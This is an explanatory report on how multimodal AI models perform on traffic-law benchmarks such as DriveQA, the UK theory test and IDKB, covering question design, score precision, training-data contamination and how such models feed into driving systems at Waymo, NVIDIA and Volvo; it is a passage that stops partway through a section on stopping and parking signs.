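# How well multimodal AI models answer traffic-law questions, and what that shows about safe driving

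## Traffic rules, driving systems and question tests

Multimodal AI models, such as Google's Gemini, take images as well as text and answer in text. Developers of cars and driving software now use them in several ways, and researchers have begun to test them with the questions that learner drivers face, such as what a sign means, who goes first at a junction and where a driver may not stop. Knowledge of traffic law is a critical element in getting a driving licence (Reed, 2021), but driving software has no equivalent requirement. Jian, Yu and colleagues point out in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) that most driving models learn their behaviour implicitly from recorded data, in training that doesn't explicitly encode the law.

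### Why avoiding collisions is not enough

A car that rolls slowly past a stop sign at an empty junction hits nothing and saves its passengers a few seconds. From October 2020, a "rolling stop" function in Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta let cars do this at all-way stops (junctions with a stop sign on every approach) at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists the conditions. The driver had to have enabled the function, visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The software also had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries linked to the function, but still recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled it.

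One problem with the rolling stop is that the software may fail to detect a cyclist who is in the junction. A full stop gives the car time to detect the cyclist and the cyclist time to notice the car. The other problem is that people plan around the stop. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb in front of a stop sign, or a driver who keeps a steady speed on the cross street, relies on the other car to follow the rule. The stop is also part of how priority passes from one driver to another. Where only some approaches have stop signs, the California statute in Public.Law's *CA Veh Code Section 21802* requires a driver facing one to stop and yield. Once that driver has done so and enters the junction, all other approaching drivers must yield.

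Austrian law allows every road user to trust others to obey the traffic rules, except children and people who evidently cannot judge the danger (JUSLINE, *§ 3 StVO 1960*). *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on encoding road rules in logic, accordingly defines a good driver as one "who follows the rules in a predictable manner". A car that obeys the rules only when its sensors detect another road user is not predictable in this sense.

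Not every breach of a traffic rule is dangerous. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 specialists about a car stuck behind a slow cyclist on a road with an empty opposite lane and a solid double yellow line, which prohibits crossing. The specialists consistently put safety first but were flexible about the line. Human drivers bend rules too, and Stampf, Knuth and colleagues (2024), in *Law and Order*, note that society partly accepts minor violations. Counting only collisions misses a rolling stop that causes no crash, but simply counting violations treats a careful pass around a cyclist like a reckless one on a blind bend. Compliance should therefore be measured separately from collisions, with some judgement about which breaches matter.

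### Six categories of rule

Traffic codes contain hundreds of provisions, so researchers group them by subject into rule categories. This section uses six. All the sample rules except the one on speed come from the California DMV's *California Driver’s Handbook*, the state's official guide for learners.

- **Signals.** At a traffic light that is not working, a driver must behave as if there were a stop sign in every direction.
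- **Signs.** A five-sided sign means that a school is near. Drivers must go slowly and stop for children in the crosswalk.
- **Right of way**, the rules that decide which road user goes first. If two vehicles reach a junction without signs at the same moment, the one on the left gives way to the one on the right.
- **Speed and distance limits.** Drivers must reduce speed in a work zone, an example that Jian and colleagues give from their study of Chinese law. Many rules of this kind turn on an exact number.
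- **Stopping and parking.** A driver may not stop in a junction and block it, and so must not enter without room to get all the way across before the light turns red.
- **Passing and turning.** A driver must not pass a vehicle that has stopped at a crosswalk, because it may be hiding a pedestrian.

A real situation can fall under several of these headings. For example, whether a left turn is legal can depend on the signal, the signs or road markings, and right of way. Whether a rule applies can also depend on what other people are doing. One of the prohibitions that Jian and colleagues describe forbids overtaking when the vehicle ahead is signalling a left turn.

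### Four steps from cue to manoeuvre

To comply with a traffic rule, a driving system must see the cue, know the rule, apply it to the scene, and carry out the manoeuvre. The broken traffic light shows how different these steps are. The system must first notice that no lamp on the signal is lit. It must then know to treat the junction as an all-way stop, a rule that is not shown in the image. To apply the rule, it has to work out which vehicle arrived first and which is on the other's right. Finally, the car has to stop before the line and go when its turn comes.

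Applying the rule is the least mechanical of the four. Lawmakers write for human readers, and *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods, describes the resulting laws as full of ambiguity and exceptions that people resolve through social norms or judges' discretion. Reed doubts that anyone could write an explicit rule for every situation on the road. The applicable rule also depends on the country, sometimes the city, and whether a revision has taken effect.

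Different tests reach different steps:

| Test | See the cue | Know the rule | Apply it to the scene | Carry out the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written question | No, the wording supplies the cue | Yes | Partly, to a scene described in words | No |
| Picture question | Yes, usually in a still image | Yes | Yes, at a single moment | No |
| Closed-loop test (the system drives, usually in simulation) | Yes | Only as far as behaviour reveals it | Yes | Yes |

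The closed-loop test in the table looks best, but its results are hard to interpret and it covers only the rules built into the simulator. When a simulated car runs a red light, the result alone doesn't show which step failed, and when it stops, it may be copying what human drivers did in its training data. Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test*, found that CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, lacked most traffic signs, and they had to add 220 sign models to it for their own picture questions. A wrong answer to a picture question is also ambiguous, because the model may have misread the image or not known the rule. Asking the same question in words helps to show which of these happened.

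### Who is driving

Responsibility for compliance depends on the type of system. With driver assistance, the car may steer and brake, but a human stays responsible for watching the road. An automated driving system does the whole driving task within stated conditions, such as a mapped service area, with no human watching. The regulator NHTSA summarizes driver assistance as "You Drive, You Monitor" and automated driving as "System Drives, You Ride". NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* places Level 3 between the two, where the system drives but a person must be ready to take over on request.

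Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta was driver assistance despite its name, so a person was supposed to be supervising when it made a rolling stop. Waymo's robotaxis have an automated driving system and carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so no one in the car is responsible for noticing if the system misreads a sign.

### How multimodal models enter vehicles

The planner is the part of a driving system that chooses the vehicle's path and speed. Developers can give this job to a multimodal model by training it to output driving actions or a path as well as words, which makes it a vision-language-action model. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes this design as *a* = *H*(*F*(*x*)). The input *x* includes camera images, the car's speed and possibly an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection". The multimodal model *F* combines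 these inputs, and an added component *H* converts the result into an action *a*, such as a list of positions the car should reach at set times.

A current example is Alpamayo 2 Super, part of what NVIDIA (2026) describes as an open family of models, simulators and datasets for building robotaxis. According to NVIDIA, it has 34 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), with 32 billion in a model that interprets video from up to seven cameras and 2 billion in a component that generates the path. It also writes out a reason for each decision, though it is easy to read too much into these reasons. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, separates language that developers use in training, language that guides planning on the road, and language that explains a decision afterwards. The survey treats language as explanation unless it demonstrably improves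 the plans. By the same logic, a model could state a right-of-way rule correctly and still output a path that breaks it.

Waymo uses its multimodal model to advise the car's planner, and does not let it control the car directly. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that fuses camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data for immediate reactions, and a slower one, trained using Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes. In the company's example, a vehicle is burning ahead. The lane beside it may be physically clear, but the slower model can send a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo's engineers explain that they consider models of this type too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness to drive alone.

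A separate layer in the Waymo car then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. A question test of the multimodal model would therefore leave out the layer that makes the final check on legality. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, defended this cautious design in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), saying that even the best models "still hallucinate", or confidently produce falsehoods. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since a shortcut would help newer rivals catch up.

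**As a source of training data.** Large models are often too big to run in a car, but they can help train smaller ones that do. NVIDIA offers Alpamayo 2 Super for this purpose too. It can label driving clips with the causes of a manoeuvre, work that takes human annotators months. Another NVIDIA model scored its labels on 8,000 clips for similarity to experts' labels. Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.652, against 0.450 for Qwen3-VL 32B, a general-purpose model. If the large model gets a rule wrong, its labels could pass the mistake on to every model trained on them, and passengers would not see the original answer.

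In May 2026 Volvo and Google demonstrated Gemini as a driver's assistant in an EX60, using the car's own cameras. In the example from Volvo Cars' announcement, *Hey Google, can I park here?*, the model reads a parking sign and explains the time limit or permit rule. Volvo presents it as an early concept. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a Waymo slide deck by Vanhoucke, shows a model handling a similar request about whether a car may park at a spot on a Wednesday at 4pm. An assistant's task is to answer questions about traffic rules, so a question test comes closest to measuring the product in this use.

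### How to read the scores

Most question tests are multiple choice, and researchers report accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly. With four options, picking at random gives an accuracy of 25% on average. If a model reliably answers a share *p* of the questions correctly and picks at random on the rest, its expected score is *p* + (1 − *p*)/4. A score of 70% therefore corresponds to reliably answering 60% of the questions. Scores in small categories also vary by chance. On 100 questions, a model that only picks at random will usually score between about 17% and 33%.

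The difficulty of a question depends a good deal on the wrong options, called distractors. A question about a picture of a 35 mph sign is easier when the distractors are "stop", "school" and "no entry" than when they are 25, 30 and 45 mph.

A model's unaided score is its accuracy when it has neither trained on the benchmark (the fixed set of test questions) nor received the relevant rule text. Researchers then try three kinds of help:

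- **Step-by-step prompting** asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. It mainly targets the application of a rule.
- **Retrieval** finds passages of a handbook or law and places them in the prompt, which supplies the rule itself. It can go wrong by matching surface keywords. Jian and colleagues describe a work-zone scene for which the search returns general speed-limit provisions in place of the work-zone ones.
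- **Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model on examples of the task. It can improve seeing, knowing and applying, but it can also teach the habits of one particular test.

Tests of driving itself are either open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop test compares the path a system plans with the one a human driver took in a recording, but the system never drives its planned path. Waymo likens this to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but doesn't react to you. NVIDIA gives the example of a car changing lanes while the vehicle alongside keeps to its recorded course, even if its driver would have braked. In a closed-loop test, the system's choices take effect and it has to deal with the consequences, including other vehicles' reactions if the simulator models them.

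Alpamayo 2 Super has been tested in both open loop and closed loop. In the open-loop test, the best of its six proposed paths over 6.4 seconds lay on average 0.911 metres from the human driver's path, against 0.916 for a smaller predecessor. In closed-loop simulation it scored 1.50 ± 0.13 against the predecessor's 1.37 ± 0.10, so the two ranges overlap. Neither result is much evidence of whether the model obeys traffic law. Open-loop error measures how closely a model matches the recorded human, so if that driver rolled through a stop sign, a model that stopped properly would score worse than one that did the same. NVIDIA lists collisions, road departures and close encounters among the failures that closed-loop testing reveals, but running a stop sign on an empty road is not any of these.

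Until recently, question sets for driving models had a similar gap. Wei and colleagues compared DriveQA, their benchmark built from US driver's handbooks, with five earlier driving sets. They found that none of the five tested reasoning about traffic rules, even though one of them, NuScenes-QA, has about 450,000 questions on 34,000 images. The earlier sets mostly asked what is in the scene, along with some basic planning such as how to avoid a collision. Alpamayo 2 Super ranks first of 37 models on another of the five, LingoQA, with a score of 79.2. That is good evidence that it can describe a street, but very little evidence that it knows traffic rules, such as what to do when a traffic light is out.

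## Written driving-test questions

Wei and colleagues built the DriveQA benchmark from US driver's handbooks. One part, DriveQA-T, describes every situation in words, without pictures, so a model can't lose marks by misreading a sign.

### Building DriveQA-T

Commercial question banks for US licence tests are closed, so Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar made their own and published it in August 2025. According to *Supplementary Material for Passing the Driving Knowledge Test*, they started from the official handbooks of all 50 states and Washington, D.C., and wrote 1,000 questions by hand. They gave these as examples to GPT-4o, a multimodal model that OpenAI released in May 2024, which drafted many more from the handbook text. People checked the drafts against the handbooks and discarded those that were wrong, redundant or ambiguous. The final set has 26,143 multiple-choice questions, each with an explanation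 of the correct answer, and the researchers kept about 4,000 of them for testing.

To compare performance across subjects, the researchers sorted the questions into 19 types. They used a language model, BERT, to turn each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm to group questions with similar lists. They then named the groups and checked the questions that fitted their group least well. This kind of clustering depends on wording as well as legal subject. For example, a question about how far from a hydrant to park could be grouped with required distances or with parking and wheel positioning.

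Some of the questions are probably too easy. The sample question in the prompt to GPT-4o is about what a driver should do before passing another vehicle. In all three wrong answers, the driver assumes something convenient, such as that the blind spot is empty. Someone who has never read a driver's handbook could pick the right answer. GPT-4o also helped write the questions it was tested on, which may have given it an advantage.

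### Scores by type of question

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4o and five small open models from 2024 with between 2 and 9 billion parameters: Gemma-2 in two sizes, Llama-3.1, Llama-3.2 and Phi-3.5-mini. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the question types closest to the six rule categories, and for alcohol.

| Question type | Five small models, unaided (lowest to highest) | GPT-4o, with retrieval and step-by-step prompting |
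|---|---|---|
| Speed and distance limits | 36.78–57.85 | 76.72 |
| Parking and wheel positioning | 35.64–54.46 | 93.75 |
| Right of way and lane selection | 27.88–79.65 | 97.27 |
| Traffic signs and signals | 42.54–77.90 | 94.32 |
| Passing in restricted situations | 37.28–71.33 | 92.59 |
| Turning | 48.39–73.66 | 92.05 |
| Alcohol limits and drink-driving law | 57.41–77.78 | 88.89 |
| Reported average | 44.15–71.00 | 91.96 |

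The two columns cannot be compared fairly because GPT-4o had help that the small models did not. The published tables give no text score for GPT-4o without that help. With the same help, the best small model, Phi-3.5-mini, averaged 77.30.

Wei and colleagues name limits, parking and intersections as the three hardest question types. This fits the small models well. The smallest, Gemma-2 2B, got 27.88% of the intersection questions right, hardly better than guessing at random. GPT-4o, however, scored above its own average on parking and intersections, and only limits was a clear weakness. Its next-lowest scores were for alcohol and for licence penalties (90.76%), which, like limits, involve many figures, such as fines and suspension periods.

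For all six models, the average published by Wei and colleagues equals the plain mean of the ten hardest types, to two decimal places, although they describe it as covering all 19. GPT-4o's accuracy over the whole set is therefore probably higher than the published 91.96%. The rules for traffic lights at intersections form a separate type, which is not among the ten hardest, so written questions about signals seem to give models less trouble than questions about limits.

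### Why numbers are hard

In a made-up example, a learner might be asked how close to a fire hydrant a driver may park in New Jersey, with options of 5, 10, 15 and 20 feet.

In New Jersey, drivers must park at least 10 feet from a fire hydrant. The distance is 15 feet in California and 5 in Iowa. A model can reason correctly that firefighters need room for their hoses, but it can't derive the 10-foot figure from that, and safety reasoning would, if anything, lead it to 20. A model trained on text from the whole country may answer 15, because California and several other large states use that figure. Step-by-step prompting doesn't help much with a figure that has to be recalled. Retrieval can help, but only if the search finds the New Jersey passage among 51 handbooks that all discuss hydrants in nearly the same words.

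Wei and colleagues suggest that models lack precise numerical reasoning. Poor recall seems a better explanation for errors on questions like this one, which require no calculation. Legislators could just as well have chosen 12 feet, so a model has to remember each state's figure.

Some of GPT-4o's errors on limits may come from the wording of the test. Wei and colleagues' prompt describes the question only as common on a US licence test, without naming a state. If the question doesn't name one either, and the retrieved passage comes from the wrong state's handbook, a model could give a figure that is correct in that state and still be marked wrong. The human checkers may have removed many such questions as ambiguous, but some could remain.

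The alcohol scores fit this explanation. The blood-alcohol limit for most adult drivers is 0.08% in every state except Utah, where it is 0.05%, so the same figure appears repeatedly in a model's training text. All five small models scored 16 to 24 points higher on alcohol than on limits. This is only suggestive, because the alcohol type also includes questions about drink-driving law that don't ask for a figure.

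Wei and colleagues also compared the models' written reasoning with the reference explanations to see whether models pick the right answer for the right reason. They used two standard measures of overlapping wording, on which 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o with retrieval scored 0.5393 on one of them, ROUGE-L. Such measures are a poor check on numerical rules because an explanation that says "15 feet" where the law requires 10 overlaps almost completely with the correct one. They also give low scores to correct explanations that use different words.

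### How precise the scores are

The number of questions behind each score can be inferred from the percentages. On a test of 101 questions, only certain percentages can occur, such as 36/101 = 35.64% and 49/101 = 48.51%. All of the small models' parking scores are percentages possible with 101 questions. By the same reasoning, their scores on limits fit 242 questions and their scores on intersections fit 226.

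For a true accuracy *p* and *n* questions, about 95% of measured scores fall within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of *p*. With *p* = 0.5, this margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way for the 101 parking questions and about 6 points for limits and intersections. Llama-3.1's parking score of 37.62 and Llama-3.2's 35.64 differ by only two correct answers, which is too small a gap to show which model is better at parking questions.

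GPT-4o's scores do not fit these counts. Its 93.75% for parking is impossible on 101 questions, where the nearest possible scores are 93.07% and 94.06%. Its scores do fit tests of about half the size, with 89 right out of 116 for limits, 45 out of 48 for parking and 107 out of 110 for intersections. This suggests that GPT-4o answered a smaller sample than the other models, though this is also an inference. If so, its true accuracy is probably between 68% and 83% for limits, 83% and 98% for parking, and 92% and 99% for intersections. The weakness on limits is then too large to be due to sampling chance, but the gap between parking and intersections could easily be.

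### Harder wrong options

Wei and colleagues also compiled a harder set of 1,249 questions, whose wrong options are more difficult to rule out. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91.96% to 78.91%, and Llama-3.1's from 55.89% to 39.87%. After a correction for guessing, the share of questions that GPT-4o answers reliably drops from 89% to 72%, and Llama-3.1's share drops to 20%.

With this many questions, chance accounts for only two or three points either way. The cause of the drop is less certain, because the starting figures are averages over ten question types and the harder set may contain harder questions as well as better distractors. Still, the result shows how much a score depends on the wrong options offered. A model's 92% accuracy when it can eliminate silly answers doesn't establish that it would give the correct rule if a driver asked for it without listing options.

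*Enhancing Legal Reasoning in Pre-trained Language Models via Knowledge Graph-Guided Multi-Task Pre-training* (2026) uses 625 text questions from an Irish theory-test collection and turns each question's four options into separate right-or-wrong judgements, which gives 2,500 test items. The model has to judge each statement by itself, so it cannot choose an option merely because the other three look worse.

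### The UK theory test

Pei, Wu and colleagues applied the pass mark for British learner drivers to AI models in *Methodology and Benchmark for Automated Driving Theory Test of Large Language Models*. The multiple-choice part of the UK test has 50 questions, and a candidate must get 43 of them (86%) right. The French pass mark is slightly higher, at 35 out of 40 (87.5%).

Pei and colleagues collected 726 practice questions from a public website for learner drivers, 617 with text only and 109 with a picture. The models received no rule text and had to reply with a single letter. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier.

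On the text questions, nine of the twelve models scored above 86%. GPT-4o scored highest with 96.60%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 95.69% (on 441 of the questions), DeepSeek-V3 with 93.68% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 93.35%. The other three were GPT-3.5-turbo, Qwen-turbo and MiniCPM3-4B, a small 4-billion-parameter model that scored 70.83%.

GPT-4o did better on the British test without help than on DriveQA-T with help, possibly because of the style of the questions. In one of Pei and colleagues' examples, a driver is waiting to turn right and parked vehicles block the view. The correct option is to stop, then edge forward carefully until the road is visible. The alternatives include waiting for a pedestrian to give the all-clear and turning round at once to find another junction. Common sense is enough to answer this question but no help with the hydrant question. The British test also covers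 topics such as vehicle handling, so a high score doesn't reflect knowledge of traffic law alone.

Whether a model passed overall depends on how its text and picture scores are combined. Pei and colleagues averaged the two scores equally, which gives one picture question as much weight as nearly six text questions. The last column counts every question equally.

| Model | Text questions | Picture questions | Plain mean | All 726 questions together |
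|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.60 | 79.82 | 88.21 | 94.08 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.35 | 77.06 | 85.21 | 90.91 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.01 | 66.97 | 77.49 | 84.85 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet fails by the plain mean but passes comfortably if each question counts equally. Pei and colleagues list it among the models that passed, but elsewhere they write that only GPT-4o did. All three models did worse on questions with pictures.

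Pei and colleagues also gave four models two official 50-question papers. GPT-4o scored 98% and 96%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 84% and 92%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash 82% and 88%. Candidates can get up to seven answers wrong and still pass, so both Gemini models would have failed one paper and passed the other. Such mixed results are to be expected from so short a test. A candidate who can answer 90% of all possible questions would still fail about one paper in eight because of which questions happened to be selected. Passing also depends only on the number of wrong answers, so a candidate could get seven questions about speed limits wrong and still pass.

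British learners must also pass a hazard perception test, in which they watch video clips and respond when a hazard starts to develop. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both failed it. Pei and colleagues cut the clips into still frames, and GPT-4o flagged a hazard in 1,409 of 1,495 frames, although only 272 contained one. It missed only two of the real hazards, but with so many false alarms its warnings would be of little use to a driver. GPT-4o had answered almost every written question correctly, so its written score was a poor guide to how it would judge a changing scene.

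### A million questions from 15 countries

The Intelligent Driving Knowledge Base (IDKB) is the largest collection of exam material in this field. In *Can LVLMs Obtain a Driver's License?*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2025) gathered handbooks and test questions in nine languages from 15 countries and added images of road signs from a simulator. IDKB contains 1,016,956 items, 84% of them exam questions. The number of distinct questions is much smaller, because the researchers had GPT-4o produce three reworded versions of the exam material. Many of the questions include pictures, so IDKB tests more than written knowledge.

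The 15 models tested all date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o scored 0.53 out of 1 on the multiple-choice exam questions, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.41. The other 13, all open models, scored between 0.10 and 0.18.

Scores that low are suspicious because random picking would average about 0.17 even with six options. Some models lost marks for not answering in the required format, which Yi-VL followed only 11% of the time. But XComposer followed it in 99% of its answers and still scored 0.13. Ignorance alone can't explain results below chance. Unfamiliar languages and a habit of choosing the same letter could both contribute. The differences between countries also suggest that the scores reflect more than knowledge of traffic law. GPT-4o exceeded 80% on the British questions, while some models scored zero on the Japanese, Korean or Spanish ones. GPT-4o's score of 0.53 therefore doesn't show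 that it knows half of traffic law.

Lu and colleagues had commercial AI models sort the items into four subjects:

- road signs and signals (38.6%)
- laws and regulations (22.2%)
- driving techniques (22.0%)
- defensive driving (17.1%)

On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did better on driving techniques and defensive driving than on laws or signs. The hydrant and blocked-view examples show the same contrast. Advice to slow down in fog is much the same everywhere, and a model can work it out from general knowledge, but it has to have learned what a particular sign means or how long a licence suspension lasts.

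### What newer models do

GPT-4o is more than two years old, and models have improved a lot since its release. *TRIP-Evaluate* (Gong, Shi and colleagues, May 2026) tested some newer models on 837 questions about transport, 596 of them text-only. The preview version of Gemini 3 Flash scored 88.8% on the full set, and no other model reached 85%. On the text-only questions, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models also passed 85%.

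These scores are lower than GPT-4o's on the UK questions, but the test is harder. It covers the work of traffic managers and road designers as well as drivers, and Gong and colleagues took more care over the options. Each wrong option contains one identifiable error, such as a missing condition or a confused concept. They also kept the four options similar in length, so a model can't gain marks by always picking the longest.

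Models also do poorly with numbers in *TRIP-Evaluate*. Gong and colleagues report a baseline accuracy of 45.6% on text questions that require a calculation, though they don't tie this figure to any one model. This doesn't confirm the DriveQA-T result, because the tasks differ. An engineer computing a safe stopping distance has to convert units, allow for the driver's reaction time and adjust for the slope of the road, while a learner only has to recall the hydrant rule. A calculator would help with the computation but not with the recall. *TRIP-Evaluate* also doesn't repeat the DriveQA-T questions on limits, so it doesn't show whether newer models have learned each state's figures.

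Separate scores for signals, stopping and parking would be more useful for judging a driving system than one overall score. *Understanding Real-World Traffic Safety through RoadSafe365 Benchmark* (2026) comes close to providing them, although it uses video of real violations instead of exam questions. The tested model correctly identified 90.00% of red-light and stop-sign violations, but only 15.79% of illegal turns and 14.29% of cases where a vehicle blocked an intersection. Red lights and stop signs share one category, so the result doesn't separate signals from signs. The low scores also combine two kinds of error, since a model may not see that a car is stuck in the intersection or may not recognise that this is illegal.

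### Were the questions in the training data?

The models may have seen the questions before, which casts doubt on all the high scores. Developers train them on huge amounts of web text, and licence questions have been online for years. The Irish collection mentioned above dates from 2016, and an Austrian one with 1,954 questions dates from 2013. *Retrieval-Based Interleaved Visual Chain-of-Thought in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (2025) presents a set of 3,931 French picture questions built from practice websites. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that models may have had access to both handbooks and tests.

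A model that learned the hydrant rule from New Jersey's handbook has learned it as a human would, and can use it in other situations. If the model has only memorised that the answer to a certain question is B, it may fail as soon as someone changes the wording.

The UK result is the most exposed to this objection. Pei and colleagues took their questions from a public site, so the 96.60% score may well include some memorised answers. DriveQA-T is less exposed because all the models Wei and colleagues tested came out before the benchmark did. They can't have memorised the finished set, although the questions GPT-4o drafted may resemble ones it had seen in training.

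Two results suggest that exposure to the web does not by itself produce high scores. Lu and colleagues collected their exam questions from the internet, and GPT-4o still got almost half of the multiple-choice ones wrong. Models that had memorised the handbooks thoroughly should also know exact figures such as parking distances, yet GPT-4o does worst on questions about limits. Memorisation probably helps most with popular questions in English and with rules that are the same in many places, so it could inflate an overall score without improving answers about local rules.

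Models may answer DriveQA's questions correctly because they have memorised the answers. This is a greater concern for newer models, because DriveQA has been public since August 2025 and developers may have trained on it, deliberately or not. Researchers can check for memorisation by shuffling the options, rewording the questions, or giving the model a handbook for an invented state with different figures and asking the same questions again. They could also ask about a law that changed after the model's training ended, because a memorised answer would then be wrong.

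## Signs, signals and right of way in pictures

A model that can state the rules in a driver's handbook may still misread a sign or misjudge which car is to the right of another. DriveQA-V, the second part of DriveQA, tests for these errors with pictures of road signs and junctions.

### Building DriveQA-V

Wei and colleagues made most of the pictures in the CARLA simulator. For the sign questions, they placed their 220 US sign models along the roads, each in a clean and a stained version. They then drove a car with a forward-facing camera past the signs. This gave about 48,000 images, taken from different distances in several towns, in seven kinds of weather and at six times of day. For each image, the AI model has to pick the correct description of the sign from four options.

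The junction part has 20,000 images and about 400,000 questions. A script placed up to four cars at a junction without signs or lights, gave each car its own colour and direction, and captured the scene from above and from one car's viewpoint. It then generated two types of question: who has right of way, and in what order the cars should go. The script had the exact position of every car, so it could also work out the answers, using four rules from driver's handbooks:

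- The car that arrived first goes first.
- If cars arrive together, the one on the left yields to the one on the right.
- A car turning left yields to oncoming traffic, even if it arrived first.
- Two cars that are both turning left may pass in front of each other without yielding.

### Signs against junctions

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4o and four small open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without fine-tuning. The ranges for signs cover four groups (regulatory, warning, guide and roadwork signs), and the ranges for junctions cover T-junctions and crossroads.

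| Model | Signs | Junctions, driver's view | Junctions, from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.75–95.11 | 50.52–55.09 | 59.14–60.36 |
| Mini-InternVL | 45.04–65.82 | 26.00–27.83 | 24.83–25.65 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 37.50–52.75 | 18.77–30.99 | 19.66–30.47 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.10–26.61 | 23.30–24.96 | 23.10–23.24 |
| VILA-1.5 | 21.46–27.78 | 15.53–15.69 | 16.86–20.35 |

After a correction for guessing, GPT-4o reliably answers more than 90% of the sign questions but only 34% to 47% of the junction questions. The open models do little or no better than chance at junctions, and VILA-1.5 does clearly worse. Wei and colleagues attribute such scores to bias, possibly a tendency to answer "no one needs to yield" whatever the picture shows.

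GPT-4o probably knows the yielding rules, since it did very well on the written right-of-way questions, although it had help from retrieval and step-by-step prompting. It seems to have trouble when it must work out the cars' positions from an image. The view from above makes this easier and raises its score by 5 to 9 points, but GPT-4o still gets about 40% of those questions wrong.

The effect of light is hard to judge from GPT-4o's scores. At T-junctions seen from the driver's viewpoint, its accuracy ranges from 66.67% in the morning to 35.71% at twilight, but the twilight figure could come from as few as 14 questions, with 5 answered correctly. A fine-tuned model's accuracy on DriveQA-V stayed between 79% and 83% at all times of day. Its accuracy varied far more between simulated towns, from 65% in the most realistically rendered one to 93% in another, so a cluttered background may be a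 bigger problem than darkness.

### A junction question worked through

In one of the published examples, three cars reach a crossroads at the same time. The blue car will turn left, while the red car and the camera car will go straight. The model has to choose the order in which they should go.

The wording does not include where the cars are, and the answer depends on it:

| Blue car | Red car | Correct order |
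|---|---|---|
| On the camera car's right | Opposite the camera car | Red, blue, camera car |
| On the camera car's left | Opposite the camera car | Camera car, blue, red |
| Opposite the camera car | On the camera car's left | Camera car, red, blue |

In the first row, the camera car has to yield to the blue car on its right, and the blue car has to yield to the red car on its own right. The second step is easy to get wrong because the red car is straight ahead in the picture, and the model has to work out left and right from the blue driver's position. The model then has to combine the two results and check the left turn against oncoming traffic.

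In *WaymoQA*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe a similar mistake by a model they fine-tuned on scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. The model correctly identified a person beside a parked car as the main hazard. It then placed an oncoming vehicle on the wrong side of another car, because the reference answer gave directions from that car's point of view. This is a single case, but it fits the idea that changing viewpoint is a large part of the difficulty.

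The four options in the DriveQA-V question include all three orders in the table. VILA-1.5 chose the remaining option (blue, red, camera car). Assuming one car on each road, that order breaks at least one of the four rules wherever the cars stand, so misreading the picture can't fully explain the error.

But the four rules don't always produce an answer. Suppose the blue car is opposite the camera car and the red car is on the right. The camera car must yield to red, red must yield to blue, and blue must yield to the camera car because blue is turning left across the camera car's path. Two of the six possible arrangements of these three cars create a circle like this. Human drivers resolve it by waving each other through, but the script had no rule for it. If the test included such scenes, some of the answers marked wrong are debatable, and GPT-4o may be somewhat better at junctions than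 its score suggests.

A correct answer covers only part of what a driving system must do at a junction. The question gives the arrival order and each car's direction in words, because a still image can't show which car stopped first. On the road, the system must watch the cars arrive and infer where they will go from their indicators and movement.

Some errors come from applying the wrong rule rather than misreading the picture. Wei and colleagues also wrote 500 questions about roundabouts. In one, a brown car is already in the roundabout and a red car is entering, so the red car has to yield. Both LLaVA models answered that whichever car arrived first should go first. The question stated where both cars were, so the models seem to have applied the rule for an ordinary junction to a roundabout.

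### Stopping and parking signs

"No Stopping" and "No Parking" are among the ten hardest of DriveQA-V's 220 sign types. Most of the other eight are rarer signs, such as "Golf Carts" and "Tractor Crossing". The published breakdown covers only the open models, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o has the same weakness.

Mini-InternVL, the best of the open models on signs, got 64% of the questions on regulatory signs right, but only 42% of those on "No Stopping" and 48% of those on "No Parking". LLaVA-1.6 got 43% right on regulatory signs overall, 5% on "No Stopping" and 22% on "No Parking". LLaVA-1.5 and VILA-1.5 scored close to chance on regulatory signs overall, so their low scores on these two signs are weak evidence that the signs are especially difficult. The samples are also small. LLaVA-1.6's 5% probably means one correct answer out of 20.

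Wei and colleagues observe that models are less accurate on signs with a lot of text or several visual elements. They didn't test why stopping and parking signs are hard, so the explanations below are partly conjecture.

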